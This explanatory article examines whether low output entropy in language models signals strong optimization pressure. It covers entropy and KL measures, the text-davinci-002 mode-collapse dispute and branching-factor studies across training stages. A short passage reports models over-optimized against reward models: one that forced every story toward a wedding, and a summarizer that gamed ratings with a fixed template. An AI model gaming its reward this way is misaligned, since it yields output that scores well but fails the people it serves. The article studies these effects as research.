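# Whether low output entropy indicates strong optimization pressure

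## Entropy, optimization pressure and distance from imitation

In machine learning, a policy assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. A chess program's policy assigns probabilities to the legal moves in a position. A language model is a policy over tokens, the words and word fragments it adds to a text one at a time. Output entropy measures how varied a policy's behaviour is. It is the average surprise of the policy's outputs, and it is zero when the policy always does the same thing.

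Output entropy, optimization pressure and distance from imitation are separate quantities, and one can change a great deal while another stays the same. Entropy measures how much the outputs vary, optimization pressure is how strongly something selected them for an outcome, and distance from imitation is how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Low entropy is often taken as a sign of strong optimization, on the reasoning that a model which answers almost identically every time must have come under heavy pressure toward some goal and moved far from the human writing it first learned to imitate. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, an essay on an early OpenAI model, inferred reinforcement learning from near-identical answers, and its author later had to correct the account of how OpenAI had trained the model.

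Most of the evidence concerns language models, which developers train in stages. A base model has learned only to predict human-written text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate chosen example outputs. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, and training makes the ones that earn more reward more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model that predicts human preferences, and the lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* stresses that such a reward is at best correlated with quality. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead uses an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Both supply an outcome signal, a reward that depends on what the output achieves. Distance is measured from a reference policy, usually the base model.

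### Entropy of tokens, replies and meanings

For a distribution that gives each option x the probability p(x), the entropy is

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Entropy is the probability-weighted average of surprisal, −log₂ p(x), which is large when option x is improbable. Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits, and a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Many papers use natural logarithms and report entropy in nats, where 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.

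Entropy can be measured over the possible next tokens. Researchers usually average this token entropy over all the positions in a reply, as Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*. Entropy can also be measured over complete replies, with each reply treated as a single option. Suppose a reference policy answers a question with reply A 70% of the time, B 20%, C 9.9% and D 0.1%. Its entropy over complete replies is about 1.16 bits, slightly more than that of a fair coin toss.

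The entropy over whole replies equals, on average, the sum of the token entropies along the reply, so small token entropies can add up to a lot of variety. A model that averages only 0.1 bits per token over 500 tokens has 50 bits of entropy over whole replies, as much as an even choice among about a quadrillion texts. It will practically never write the same reply twice, even though each step looks nearly deterministic.

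Different texts can also mean the same thing. A model that answers "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" equally often has 1.58 bits of entropy over the wording of its answers and zero over their meaning. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives this as the reason for semantic entropy, which measures the spread over distinct meanings. Token entropy takes less compute because it needs only one generation and no comparison between answers, but *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) points out that it is computed entirely in token space.

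*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) found that repeated samples tended to vary more in meaning when entropy per token was higher, and that fine-tuning nearly tripled how strongly this variety responded to token entropy. A tuned model with half the token entropy of its base model therefore need not have half the variety of meanings.

A tuned model can have lower output entropy than its base model. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) compared a base model with its tuned counterpart on eight open prompts, such as "Think of a food", sampling fifty replies to each. The tuned model settled on fewer topics for every prompt. The study also shows that entropy depends heavily on the text used to measure it. The tuned chat model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median token entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats when reading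 ordinary web pages. Only the first figure is strictly output entropy, and quoting the second would make the same model seem highly uncertain.

### What "optimized" can mean

Optimization pressure is harder to define than entropy. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposed measuring optimization by its results. The method ranks the possible outcomes by preference and takes the probability that, with no optimizer at work, the outcome would have been at least as good as the actual one. Optimization power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal of that probability. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) restates the idea with an explicit default distribution. In its example, reaching the second best of eight equally likely outcomes takes 2 bits, because the probability of doing at least that well by chance is one in four.

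If a judge ranks D first among the four replies, a policy that always gives D scores 9.97 bits on this measure, because the reference does that well only once in a thousand tries. If the judge ranks A first, always giving A scores only 0.51 bits, even though the judge considers that policy perfect. If the judge ranks D last, always giving D scores zero, because every reply is at least as good as D.

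Two objections to the measure matter for language models. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two adjacent buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but the measure assigns vastly more optimization power to pressing the first. The same commenter argued that finding the right default distribution is most of the problem. This second problem is milder for language models, because the base model is an explicit default whose probabilities anyone with access can read. The choice of base model still matters, because a different one gives a different number of bits.

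Optimization power doesn't measure how much computation the search took. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post distinguished power from "effort", or pressure, which is something like the number of training passes times the computation each one takes. A long training run can use a lot of effort and leave the model roughly where it began, and a lucky guess can find the best reply with almost no effort.

A policy can also be close to optimal and still have high entropy. The lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* give the standard definition from reinforcement learning theory, in which a policy is ε-optimal if its expected return in every state is at most ε below the best attainable. Suppose D scores 10 points and C scores 9.9. A policy that picks each half the time averages 9.95 points, only 0.05 below the best possible score, and has a full bit of entropy.

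Optimization pressure is how strongly training or selection favours outputs that score well on some outcome, relative to what the reference policy would have produced. Bits of optimization power and closeness to the optimum are possible effects of this pressure, and training effort is the resources used to apply it.

### Why pressure can remove variety

The argument that low output entropy indicates strong optimization pressure starts from the theorem that a finite decision problem with a single decision maker always has a deterministic optimal policy. The textbook chapter *Markov Decision Problems* proves this by showing that a policy that randomizes is equivalent to a lottery over deterministic policies. The lottery's expected payoff is the weighted average of theirs, so it cannot exceed that of the best deterministic policy. Randomness therefore adds no expected reward at the optimum,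 and it reduces expected reward whenever the policy puts weight on an inferior action. Games against other players are different, as the chapter notes.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) builds the link into its definition of optimization pressure. One of its training methods maximizes reward plus α times the policy's entropy, and it defines pressure as e^−α, so pressure rises as the entropy bonus shrinks. For a single choice between an action worth 1 point and an action worth 0, the best policy at α = 1 picks the better action 73% of the time and has 0.84 bits of entropy. At α = 0.1, it picks that action 99.995% of the time and has less than 0.001 bits of entropy. Low entropy does indicate high pressure in this setup, but only because the experimenters varied pressure by changing the weight on entropy.

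To imitate human text well, a base model has to spread its probability wherever writers might continue in several ways. Asvin G. and Lindsey note that this irreducible uncertainty limits how confident a good predictor can be. A model that gives one fixed answer where people would give hundreds predicts people poorly, so something other than successful prediction has probably shaped it. Reinforcement learning is an obvious candidate. When Xu and colleagues trained a mathematical language model with a common RLVR method, its token entropy started at about 0.25, dropped sharply within the first 50 training steps and then settled near zero.

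This is the strongest form of the inference, and it is reasonable, but the theorem guarantees only that some optimal policy is deterministic. *The Fundamental Theorem* notes that ties between actions can be extremely common. If an optimal action is duplicated, for example, the copy is equally good, and a policy can split its choices between the two in any proportion and remain optimal. Ties are easy to find in language, where a correct answer has many wordings and a checker that scores only the final number rewards them all equally.

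### Why low entropy does not prove pressure

The converse inference, from low entropy to strong optimization, fails because a policy can be deterministic without having been optimized. If a single die roll picks a reply and the policy gives that reply forever, the policy has zero entropy even though no score influenced the choice. With four possible replies to each of ten questions, there are 4¹⁰ deterministic policies, just over a million. All of them have zero entropy, but only one is optimal unless there are ties. Yudkowsky's post gives a simpler example, a coin that always comes up heads. There is no need to attribute a goal to the coin, because "it always comes up heads" already predicts everything it will do.

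A language model's output can have zero entropy without any training on reward. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step instead of sampling from the distribution. When a user switches a base model to this setting, it produces the same text for the same prompt every time, so the model and the decoding rule together form a policy with zero entropy.

Less extreme settings have a similar effect, partly by changing the model's own predictions. Temperature is a number that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before sampling, and greedy decoding is the limit as it goes to zero. Asvin G. and Lindsey used the base version of Llama-3.1-70B to continue passages of web text at several temperatures. At temperature 1, the entropy of the model's predictions stayed roughly flat as the text went on. At lower temperatures it declined, apparently because a run of unsurprising tokens leads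 the model to predict more of the same.

Entropy can also fail to track optimization pressure when a reward is present. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to complete tasks with software tools. Its entropy collapsed under one algorithm. After they switched to a different 16-bit number format and fixed a rounding error, entropy rose under the same algorithm, with the same task and reward. Across their experiments, the runs that kept less entropy during training tended to score worse on the test tasks, so the less varied policies were generally further from the optimum.

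Reward can raise a policy's entropy as well as lower it. Petrenko and colleagues explain that reinforcing an action that is already likely concentrates the distribution, while reinforcing an unlikely one flattens it. Pressure toward a rare output therefore raises entropy at first, and lowers it only once that output has become common.

Low entropy is evidence of optimization pressure only to the extent that pressure produces it more often than the alternatives do. Those alternatives include narrow training examples, a decoding setting and a question with only one sensible answer. Taricco (2026), in the review *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, likewise allows that low token entropy may reflect confident reasoning, premature collapse or overfitting, depending on the stage of training and the test. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* made a parallel point about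 improbable outcomes: a 10-bit result is evidence that there was no optimizer if any optimizer would have reached 100 bits.

### Distance from the reference

The usual measure of how far a policy has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write π for the policy and ρ for the reference. The KL divergence is the average of log₂ [π(x)/ρ(x)] over the policy's own outputs, and splitting the logarithm gives an identity that Taricco's review also states:

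KL(π‖ρ) = −Σ π(x) log₂ ρ(x) − H(π).

The first term is the average surprisal under the reference, which measures how improbable outputs drawn from the policy are under the reference. The second term, the policy's own entropy, is subtracted because any varied policy produces outputs that are individually improbable. This is true even of the reference itself, whose average surprisal equals its entropy, so the subtraction makes its distance from itself zero.

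Entropy enters with a minus sign, which is the grain of truth in the inference: at a fixed surprisal, a less varied policy is further away. But surprisal rarely stays fixed. Here are some policies built from the four replies, in bits:

| Policy | Entropy | Average surprisal under the reference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference itself | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0 |
| Always A | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
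| Always D | 0 | 9.97 | 9.97 |
| Half C, half D | 1.00 | 6.65 | 5.65 |
| D raised to 30%, the rest scaled down | 1.69 | 3.80 | 2.11 |

"Always A" and "always D" have the same entropy, but "always D" is almost twenty times as far from the reference. An even mixture of C and D has nearly as much entropy as the reference but is 5.65 bits away from it. The last policy, which might be an early stage of training toward D, has more entropy than the reference and is about four times as far from it as "always A" is.

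For a deterministic policy, the entropy term is zero, so the KL divergence equals the surprisal of its one reply under the reference. The closest deterministic policy therefore always gives the reference's most likely reply. Greedy decoding similarly picks the most likely token at each step, but the divergence adds up over a text. If that token always has a probability of 0.7, 500 greedy tokens produce about 257 bits of divergence without any outcome signal. KL does not show why the policy moved away from the reference, and because it is an average, it puts no firm limit on how much more likely any single output can become.

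Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep a model near its reference, but this does not guarantee varied output. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) shows that with a weak penalty and equal rewards for correct answers, the objective itself tends to favour a policy concentrated on one high-reward region. Suppose that replies A and D are equally correct and that B and C are wrong. The standard penalty preserves the reference's odds between equally rewarded replies, which are 700 to 1 for A over D. Once the reward has eliminated B and C, the best policy therefore gives A 99.9% of the time and has an entropy under 0.02 bits. The preference for A over D comes entirely from the reference.

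## text-davinci-002: a narrow model blamed on the wrong training method

In 2022 OpenAI sold access to a family of language models called GPT-3. The original base model was davinci, and text-davinci-002 was a later version that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. That November a researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture, who writes under the name Janus, published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which collected cases where text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same answer every time. The term "mode collapse" comes from an older kind of generative model that sometimes got stuck producing a few kinds of output. The essay's first title attributed the problem to RLHF.

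### Bugs, random numbers and attractors

Janus asked both models "Are bugs real?" at temperature 1, a setting that leaves a model's probabilities unchanged. The base model's replies varied widely. The tuned model kept replying that there was no single answer to the question, and it often gave a single token a probability above 99%.

Janus also asked both models for a random integer between 0 and 100. The base model spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. People are poor at picking random numbers, so a good imitator of human text might have favourites too. To rule out this explanation, Janus rewrote the prompt so that the speaker only reported the roll of a fair die. text-davinci-002 still had a favourite, this time the highest number.

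Depending on the prompt's wording, the favourite number's probability ranged from about 10% to about 70%. A fair draw from 0 to 100 has 6.7 bits of entropy. A model that gives one number 70% and splits the rest evenly has 2.9 bits, but with a 10% favourite it has 6.4 bits, close to a fair draw's. When Janus had text-davinci-002 imitate a Python interpreter, its numbers were more evenly spread than the base model's.

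When a prompt asks for a random number, the entropy a tuned policy has lost can also measure its distance from the reference policy. If the reference policy is exactly uniform, every number has the same surprisal under it, so the KL divergence equals the lost entropy. For the model that gives one number 70% of the time, that is 3.8 bits. Few other prompts have a reference distribution this even.

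Some people suggested to Janus that tuning had only had the effect of lowering the temperature. Janus tested this by raising the temperature. At 1.4 the answers about bugs barely changed, and by 1.9 they had turned into nonsense without first becoming usefully varied. The tuned model's ranking of numbers also seemed unrelated to the base model's, whereas changing the temperature preserves the ranking. Tuning had therefore shifted the distribution as well as sharpened it.

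The sameness extended to whole replies. Janus edited a reply about bugs partway through, adding a clause about people who mistake shadows for substance, and let the model continue at temperature 0. The continuation fitted the new clause but ended with exactly the same sentence as before. Janus called such endpoints attractors and found none in the base model, even at low temperatures.

### The inference to RLHF and its correction

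Janus first suspected overfitting, in which a model learns a pattern in its training examples too well. A cautious stock answer to controversial questions could have spread to harmless ones. But text-davinci-002 was just as repetitive with "greentexts", anecdotes in the style of the message board 4chan. In stories about a lawyer whose client was a Google chatbot, the narrator kept walking out soon after the story began. These stories seemed too different from any tuning data for overfitting to explain the repetition.

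By the reasoning in the previous section, near-certainty about one arbitrary answer pointed to some training beyond prediction, so RLHF looked like a better explanation. The attractors also made Janus suspect that OpenAI had trained the model based on how whole outputs turned out.

On 19 November Janus published a correction saying that, according to several credible sources, OpenAI did not train text-davinci-002 with RLHF. The mistake was easy to make because OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced the instruction-following models, presents RLHF as the core technique and mentions only in a footnote that the versions on sale used a "similar but slightly different training method". Janus had discussed the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had objected.

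OpenAI later described the method, which it called FeedME. It was supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations by human writers and on model outputs that human labellers had rated 7 out of 7.

Janus was therefore wrong about the algorithm, but human ratings had still shaped the model. Keeping only the top-rated samples selects for an outcome. If labellers gave the top mark to one sample in ten, a model that perfectly imitated those samples would have a KL divergence of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, from the original source of the samples. Researchers disagreed about whether this kind of training counts as reinforcement learning.

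Selection by rating does not easily explain the preference for 97, though. A labeller who sees one number at a time has little reason to rate 97 above 56, and a filter that accepts every number leaves their relative odds unchanged. The preference more likely came from a few influential examples or from the models that wrote the samples. Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the samples came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. If some of those models had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have learned its narrowness from their samples.

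### The comparison with text-davinci-003

Soon after the correction, OpenAI released text-davinci-003, which it had trained with RLHF. This made a more direct test possible, and in March 2023 a follow-up from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported one. Four models with similar names matter here:

| Model | Training | Response to Janus's first random-integer prompt |
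|---|---|---|
| davinci | Original GPT-3 base model | Fairly even, with a slight preference for 42 |
| code-davinci-002 | Later base model, and the starting point for the next two | Usually much like davinci |
| text-davinci-002 | Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and top-rated samples | Strong preference for 97 |
| text-davinci-003 | RLHF | No collapse onto 97 |

The model with RLHF did not show the collapse that had started the discussion. The follow-up also compared entropies on four prompts: two of Janus's requests for a random integer, a Python session and a command typed into a terminal. The base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the tuned models. On a fifth prompt, which asked for a number "uniformly at random between 1 and 100", the base model had lower entropy than all the tuned models, including the one with RLHF.

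The follow-up gave a reason to expect this. RLHF usually includes a KL penalty, which should keep the tuned model's entropy close to the original model's, while ordinary fine-tuning usually has none. The penalty constrains entropy only loosely, though, since the "always A" policy in the previous section had zero entropy and was still close to its reference.

The evidence was thin because it came from only five prompts, and two of those were unlikely to show a collapse. Janus had already found that text-davinci-002 produced well-spread numbers when it imitated a Python interpreter, the form those two prompts took. On the "uniformly at random" prompt, text-davinci-002 did not seem to answer with a number, so only the base model and text-davinci-003 can be compared there.

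OpenAI's interface also did not report the probability of every token. The follow-up therefore added error bars to show how high the entropy could be if the unreported probability were spread evenly over all the other tokens. This uncertainty can be large. If 10% of the probability is unreported and the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, the entropy is uncertain by about 1.6 bits.

The first version of the follow-up also used the wrong base model, davinci, and reported a case in which davinci had by far the lowest entropy. Commenters pointed out that both tuned models had started from code-davinci-002, as Janus had already guessed in a footnote. With that base model, the author at first found no case as stark, and then revised the post around it. Outsiders had so little information about these models that one researcher identified their origins by experiment. *Anomalous tokens reveal the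 original identities of Instruct models*, from February 2023, describes how certain odd tokens made GPT-3 models behave strangely and how tuned models shared these quirks with their base models.

The follow-up also tried to reproduce the greentext result. In six of ten completions by davinci, a character left early, much as in Janus's stories, so the repeated plot was weak evidence of a collapse. But davinci was the wrong base model, and the author had set the temperature to 0.3, which reduces variety in any model.

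The follow-up made a more modest claim than its title might suggest. It acknowledged that the technical report on GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, showed lower entropy and poorer calibration (a weaker match between confidence and accuracy) after RLHF. It also accepted that policies trained too hard against a reward model have low entropy. It argued that the pattern was less clear than many people believed, and its author knew of no strong argument for why RLHF should cause more collapse than other fine-tuning. The random-number result also does not extend to every model trained with RLHF. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) found a preference for 7 among later aligned models.

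### Stories that all end in a wedding

One commenter on the follow-up got the opposite impression from a few hours of writing Japanese waka with these models. The commenter got only greeting-card sentiment from text-davinci-003, while text-davinci-002 varied its topics and even its verse form. In this informal test, davinci's output was the most varied and text-davinci-003's the least.

The commenter suggested that next-token entropy was the wrong thing to measure. A chess player in a winning position may have many equally good moves at every turn that all lead to victory. An observer who measured only the variety of moves would miss how predictable the result was.

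The commenter's main example came from *Mysteries of mode collapse*. Paul Christiano, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, told Janus about a GPT model that the company had accidentally trained too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. Every story the model continued ended up at a wedding party. Usually the plot led there sensibly, but in at least one case the model ended the story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding party. The reward model had probably rated weddings as positive more confidently than other happy events, which would make a wedding the highest-scoring ending for any story.

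A simplified calculation shows how easily token entropy could miss this. Suppose a base model writes stories of 300 tokens with an average entropy of 2 bits per token, or 600 bits per story. Suppose also that its stories have 100 equally likely kinds of ending, one of which is a wedding, and that each kind leaves the same amount of variety in the rest of the text. The entropy of a story is the entropy of its ending plus the entropy that remains once the ending is fixed:

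600 = log₂ 100 + 593.4 = 6.6 + 593.4.

Suppose training removes every ending except the wedding and changes nothing else. The entropy over endings falls from 6.6 bits to zero. The entropy over whole stories falls only to 593.4 bits, and the average per token falls from 2.00 to 1.98. The two models would look the same on a graph of token entropy, although one of them can now end a story only with a wedding.

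KL divergence has the same weakness when researchers average it over tokens. The wedding model diverges from the base model by 6.6 bits over a whole story, but by only 0.02 bits per token. If the goal is a wedding ending, the wedding model's optimization power is also 6.6 bits, because the base model ends one story in a hundred with a wedding.

Christiano's story is only an anecdote. As far as he knew, OpenAI did not investigate further, and the company had tried the model only on prompts from fiction. Nobody published its token entropy, so the commenter could say only that it might have been close to normal. Janus cites another overtrained OpenAI model whose narrowness was visible in its wording. This model, a summarizer, had learned to score highly on a model of human ratings, and its summaries all followed one template, including misspellings such as "postponees".

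The objection also doesn't affect the random-number results. An integer between 0 and 100 is a single token in these models, so the entropy of the next token is also the entropy of the answer. On Janus's first prompt, text-davinci-003's answers were more varied than text-davinci-002's. But the objection does undermine generalizing from a few number prompts to a claim about RLHF, because stories and poems can be narrow in ways that single numbers can't.

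Variety of meaning is harder to measure than variety of tokens. The commenter proposed using embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings should lie close together. The follow-up's author had already tried this with OpenAI's embedding model and given up because it placed similar completions far apart. Ordinary use is not a reliable check either. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an essay on how tuning reduces variety, points out that users see the loss only across many outputs, while each single output may look better than before.

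Later work found narrowness at a scale between single tokens and whole stories. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) describes "anchor spans", stretches of text that recur across many samples for the same prompt and seem to act as scaffolding for the rest. Averaging entropy over tokens mixes these spans with the freer text between them. *Predicting vs. Acting* also argues that this predictability is probably unavoidable in a model that writes long, coherent replies, and so is not just a side effect of RLHF.

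The davinci episode therefore counts against inferring a training method from low entropy. Observers saw a narrow model and concluded that OpenAI had used RLHF, when it had used supervised fine-tuning. The comparison that seemed to show RLHF was not to blame for narrowness measured the entropy of single tokens, and the result might have been different if the author had compared the endings of stories or the forms of poems. Even a correct measurement of narrowness may reveal little about how developers trained the model. *Generative AI mode collapse* observes that text from ChatGPT has spread so widely that models without RLHF learn to imitate its narrowness. A narrow model may only have copied the effects of optimization pressure on a different model.

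Outsiders can no longer rerun the comparison. OpenAI was already withdrawing code-davinci-002 in March 2023, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* gave developers until 4 January 2024 to stop using the older tuned models. A better experiment would take one base model, tune it in stages on known data and measure the variety of its outputs after each stage. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* takes this approach with a typical tuning process.

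## Chat models: clear requests, known answers and fixed formats

A chat model is a language model that its developer has tuned to follow instructions and answer questions. Chat models usually give less varied answers than their base models, and observers readily attribute this to reinforcement learning, as the text-davinci-002 dispute showed. Part of the difference has more ordinary causes. Any competent policy, including an untuned base model, has low entropy when the request leaves little open, the answer is well known or the format is fixed.

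### When there is little to choose between

If a base model's prompt is only "How do I get red wine out of a carpet?", the next line could be an answer, another question from the same forum user or an advertisement for a cleaning firm, so the model has to spread probability over all of these. A chat model's prompt marks the question as a user's request, so only a reply makes sense. This lowers the chat model's entropy even if it has learned no more about carpets than the base model has.

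Well-known facts have the same effect. After "Water is made of hydrogen and", a base model puts nearly all its probability on "oxygen", because nearly every writer would continue that way. The base model is the reference policy here, so its distance from the reference is zero however low its entropy is.

A fixed format lowers the average entropy per token without necessarily removing any options. Suppose a reply has 20 tokens, a template fixes 18 of them, and each of the other two is equally likely to be any of eight words. The reply has 6 bits of entropy, or 0.3 bits per token. Without the template, the same two words still have 6 bits, but the average is ten times higher, at 3 bits per token. There are 64 possible replies in both cases.

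The same trained model, text-davinci-002, could have low or high output entropy depending on the prompt. *Mysteries of mode collapse* reports that questions and instructions were very likely to produce near-identical answers. The model also tended to repeat earlier text almost word for word when the prompt gave it a plausible reason to. Including examples that clearly differed from one another in the prompt sometimes restored the variety.

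Developers may also want a single answer. Paul Christiano made this point in a reply to Janus about text-davinci-002. Suppose a user asks whether a claim is true, and the model's probability that it is true is 80%. The intended behaviour, Christiano wrote, is to say "probably" every time, and not to say "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time. Christiano expected that the model was not competent enough to do this and would just say "yes" every time. If such claims really are true 80% of the time, the three policies compare as follows:

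| Policy | Output entropy | What a user gets |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" 80% of the time, "no" 20% | 0.72 bits | A definite answer that is wrong 32% of the time |
| Always "probably" | 0 | A rough statement of the model's uncertainty |
| Always "yes" | 0 | A definite answer that is wrong 20% of the time |

A model that always answers "probably" has the same zero entropy as one that always answers "yes", but only "probably" conveys that the claim may be false. Zero entropy can be appropriate for a careful assistant answering such a question, but it is less desirable when a user wants several story ideas to choose from. Christiano pointed out that a reward model scores one reply at a time, so its score can't depend on variety across replies. RLHF therefore does little to encourage varied answers, even where people would value them.

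### The branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how much narrower chat models are than their base models. Their measure, the branching factor, is the exponential of the average entropy per token. If a reply has N tokens and the entropy over whole replies is H nats, the branching factor is

B = exp(H/N).

A language model's possible replies form a tree that branches at every token. The branching factor is the number of branches per step in an evenly branching tree with the same total entropy. A branching factor of 12 means that each token has, on average, the same entropy as a roll of a fair 12-sided die, about 3.6 bits. A branching factor of 1.2 is about 0.26 bits per token.

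Even 1.2 leaves room for a lot of different text. Over 100 tokens it compounds to 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 83 million effective replies.

The branching factor is an average, so it doesn't show where in a reply the choices occur. Yang and colleagues give the example of two models that write two tokens each. One has two equally likely options at each step. The other has four equally likely options at the first step and only one at the second. Both models have four equally likely replies and a branching factor of 2, but the second model's first token determines the whole reply.

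The branching factor also doesn't measure differences in meaning. An even choice between two near-synonyms gives a branching factor of 2 for that step, while a 99% chance of one word and a 1% chance of another that leads to a completely different text gives only about 1.06. The researchers compared the branching factor with a standard count of distinct word sequences and found no consistent correlation. The two measures moved together for some models and tasks and in opposite directions for others.

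### How much narrower chat models are

The main experiment compared base and chat versions of Meta's open Llama-2 and Llama-3 models, with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters. The researchers sampled 50 replies per prompt on five tasks: exam questions, writing on a topic while avoiding banned words, continuing news articles, continuing stories, and continuing strings of random tokens.

The chat models' branching factors were typically two to five times lower than the base models', a difference of roughly 1 to 2.3 bits per token. The gap was widest at the start of a reply, where tuning reduced the branching factor from about 12 to about 1.2 in the most extreme cases. Tuning also affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did.

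Two sampling choices affect these numbers. At each step the researchers kept only the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. If a model gives one token 91%, this cut removes every alternative and the recorded entropy is zero, while the full distribution has at least 0.44 bits. A sample of 50 replies also misses rare ones, so the researchers advise reading the branching factors as lower bounds and trusting the ratios between models more. The cut could affect the ratios too, because chat models more often give a single token over 90% of the probability.

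The prompts also differed, because the researchers gave them to the chat models inside the official chat format, which marks each prompt as a user's message. Some of the measured gap may come from the format making clear what kind of text should follow. This matters most for the random strings, where the ratio between base and chat models was largest, at about ten to one. A random string contains no request and has no known answer, so neither can explain the gap. But a chat model that receives a random string as a user's message can still give a stock reply, such as asking what the user meant, while a base model has only the string to continue.

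More detailed prompts did not reliably narrow the range of replies. Longer extracts from news articles generally lowered the branching factor, but longer lists of banned words raised it. Yang and colleagues suggest that models have trouble with negated instructions. A simpler possibility is that a ban rules out likely words without making any particular alternative likely.

The branching factor usually declined as a reply got longer, in both base and chat models. To find out why, the researchers replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a reply with random ones and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped and then generally fell again. They concluded that the decline comes mostly from models continuing their own text, while tuning determines how low the branching factor is and makes the early fall steeper. Surprising information had a similar effect to random tokens. In one test, the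 prompt described a warehouse robot carrying a package down a corridor. The branching factor tended to be higher after feedback that a cart was blocking the way than after feedback that the plan was working, though the difference was small for the most heavily tuned models.

A long reply usually has a lower average entropy than a short one from the same model, so anyone who compares models' entropy as evidence about their training has to match the lengths of the replies.

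When the task is clear, the format is established and the temperature is low, a base model's output can be almost as narrow as a chat model's. In a separate test, the researchers used science and mathematics exam questions, put five worked examples in the prompt and lowered the temperature to 0.6. The base version of Llama-3-70B had a branching factor of 1.31, and the chat version had 1.28. Their accuracy was also similar, at 78.0% and 78.5%.

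The two models still differed under other sampling settings. When the researchers raised the temperature to 1 and stopped cutting off improbable tokens, the base model's accuracy fell to 63.5% and the chat model's only to 75.9%. The base model gave poor continuations enough probability to hurt its accuracy when they could be sampled.

### Which stage of training removes the variety

Several studies have measured output variety after each training stage, and in many cases it falls most during supervised fine-tuning. If low entropy came mainly from optimization toward an outcome, variety should instead fall most in the stages that use an outcome signal.

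Yang and colleagues tested a publicly released series of models on story writing. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. Further training with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF, lowered it to 2.17. These reductions equal about 0.79 and 0.11 bits per token, respectively. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model, also lowered the branching factor to 2.17.

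The training stage that lowered the branching factor more differed between two sizes of OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released its intermediate versions. In the 7-billion-parameter version, supervised fine-tuning lowered it by 42.3% and DPO, the preference-training stage, lowered it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, supervised fine-tuning lowered it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%.

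The order of training stages also complicates the comparison, because a later stage can remove only the diversity that earlier stages have left. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) studied two lines of models, Think and Instruct, that went through the same three kinds of stage. Supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity in the Think line and 38% in the Instruct line. DPO then removed more from Instruct, which had more left. The study attributes Think's larger early loss to its uniform example replies, which came from two teacher models.

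A third line, RL-Zero, skipped the first two stages and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. It kept at least 71% of the base model's diversity on every task, with a median of 94%. This is better evidence than the staged comparisons, because the reinforcement learning started with the base model's full diversity. Training on an outcome removed much less diversity here than training on examples did.

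Reinforcement learning did reduce variety in other cases. On a set of school mathematics problems, it removed another 37% of the base model's diversity from the Instruct line, apparently by concentrating probability on the dominant correct method. In the Think line, however, the same stage increased the variety of meanings on most tasks. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measured how surprising each new reply to a prompt is, given the earlier replies. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, this kind of variety fell after supervised fine-tuning, again after DPO and again after RLVR.

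A large fall in entropy during supervised fine-tuning doesn't completely rule out outcome pressure. The pressure could have acted on the choice of examples or on a model that wrote them, as may have happened with text-davinci-002, and we can't tell which from the final model's entropy.

### Does tuning only choose the opening?

To explain why tuning narrows chat models so much, Yang and colleagues suggest that a base model can already produce low-entropy text, such as the predictable prose of a helpful answer, but rarely starts to by itself. In their account, tuning mostly makes the model begin with characteristic words such as "Sure", and the model then continues using what it had learned before tuning.

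They tested this with nudging, which Yu Fei and colleagues had developed to improve base models' answers without training. The base version of Llama-3-70B wrote most of each reply. Whenever its most likely next token had a low probability, the much smaller chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word before the base model continued. Most of these interventions came early in the reply. The branching factor fell quickly on general instructions and more slowly on exam questions.

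Using a small chat model makes it unlikely that the result comes from extra ability, because the 8-billion-parameter model is less capable than the 70-billion-parameter one. The experiment therefore shows that a base model can write low-entropy replies with a little help and no change to its parameters.

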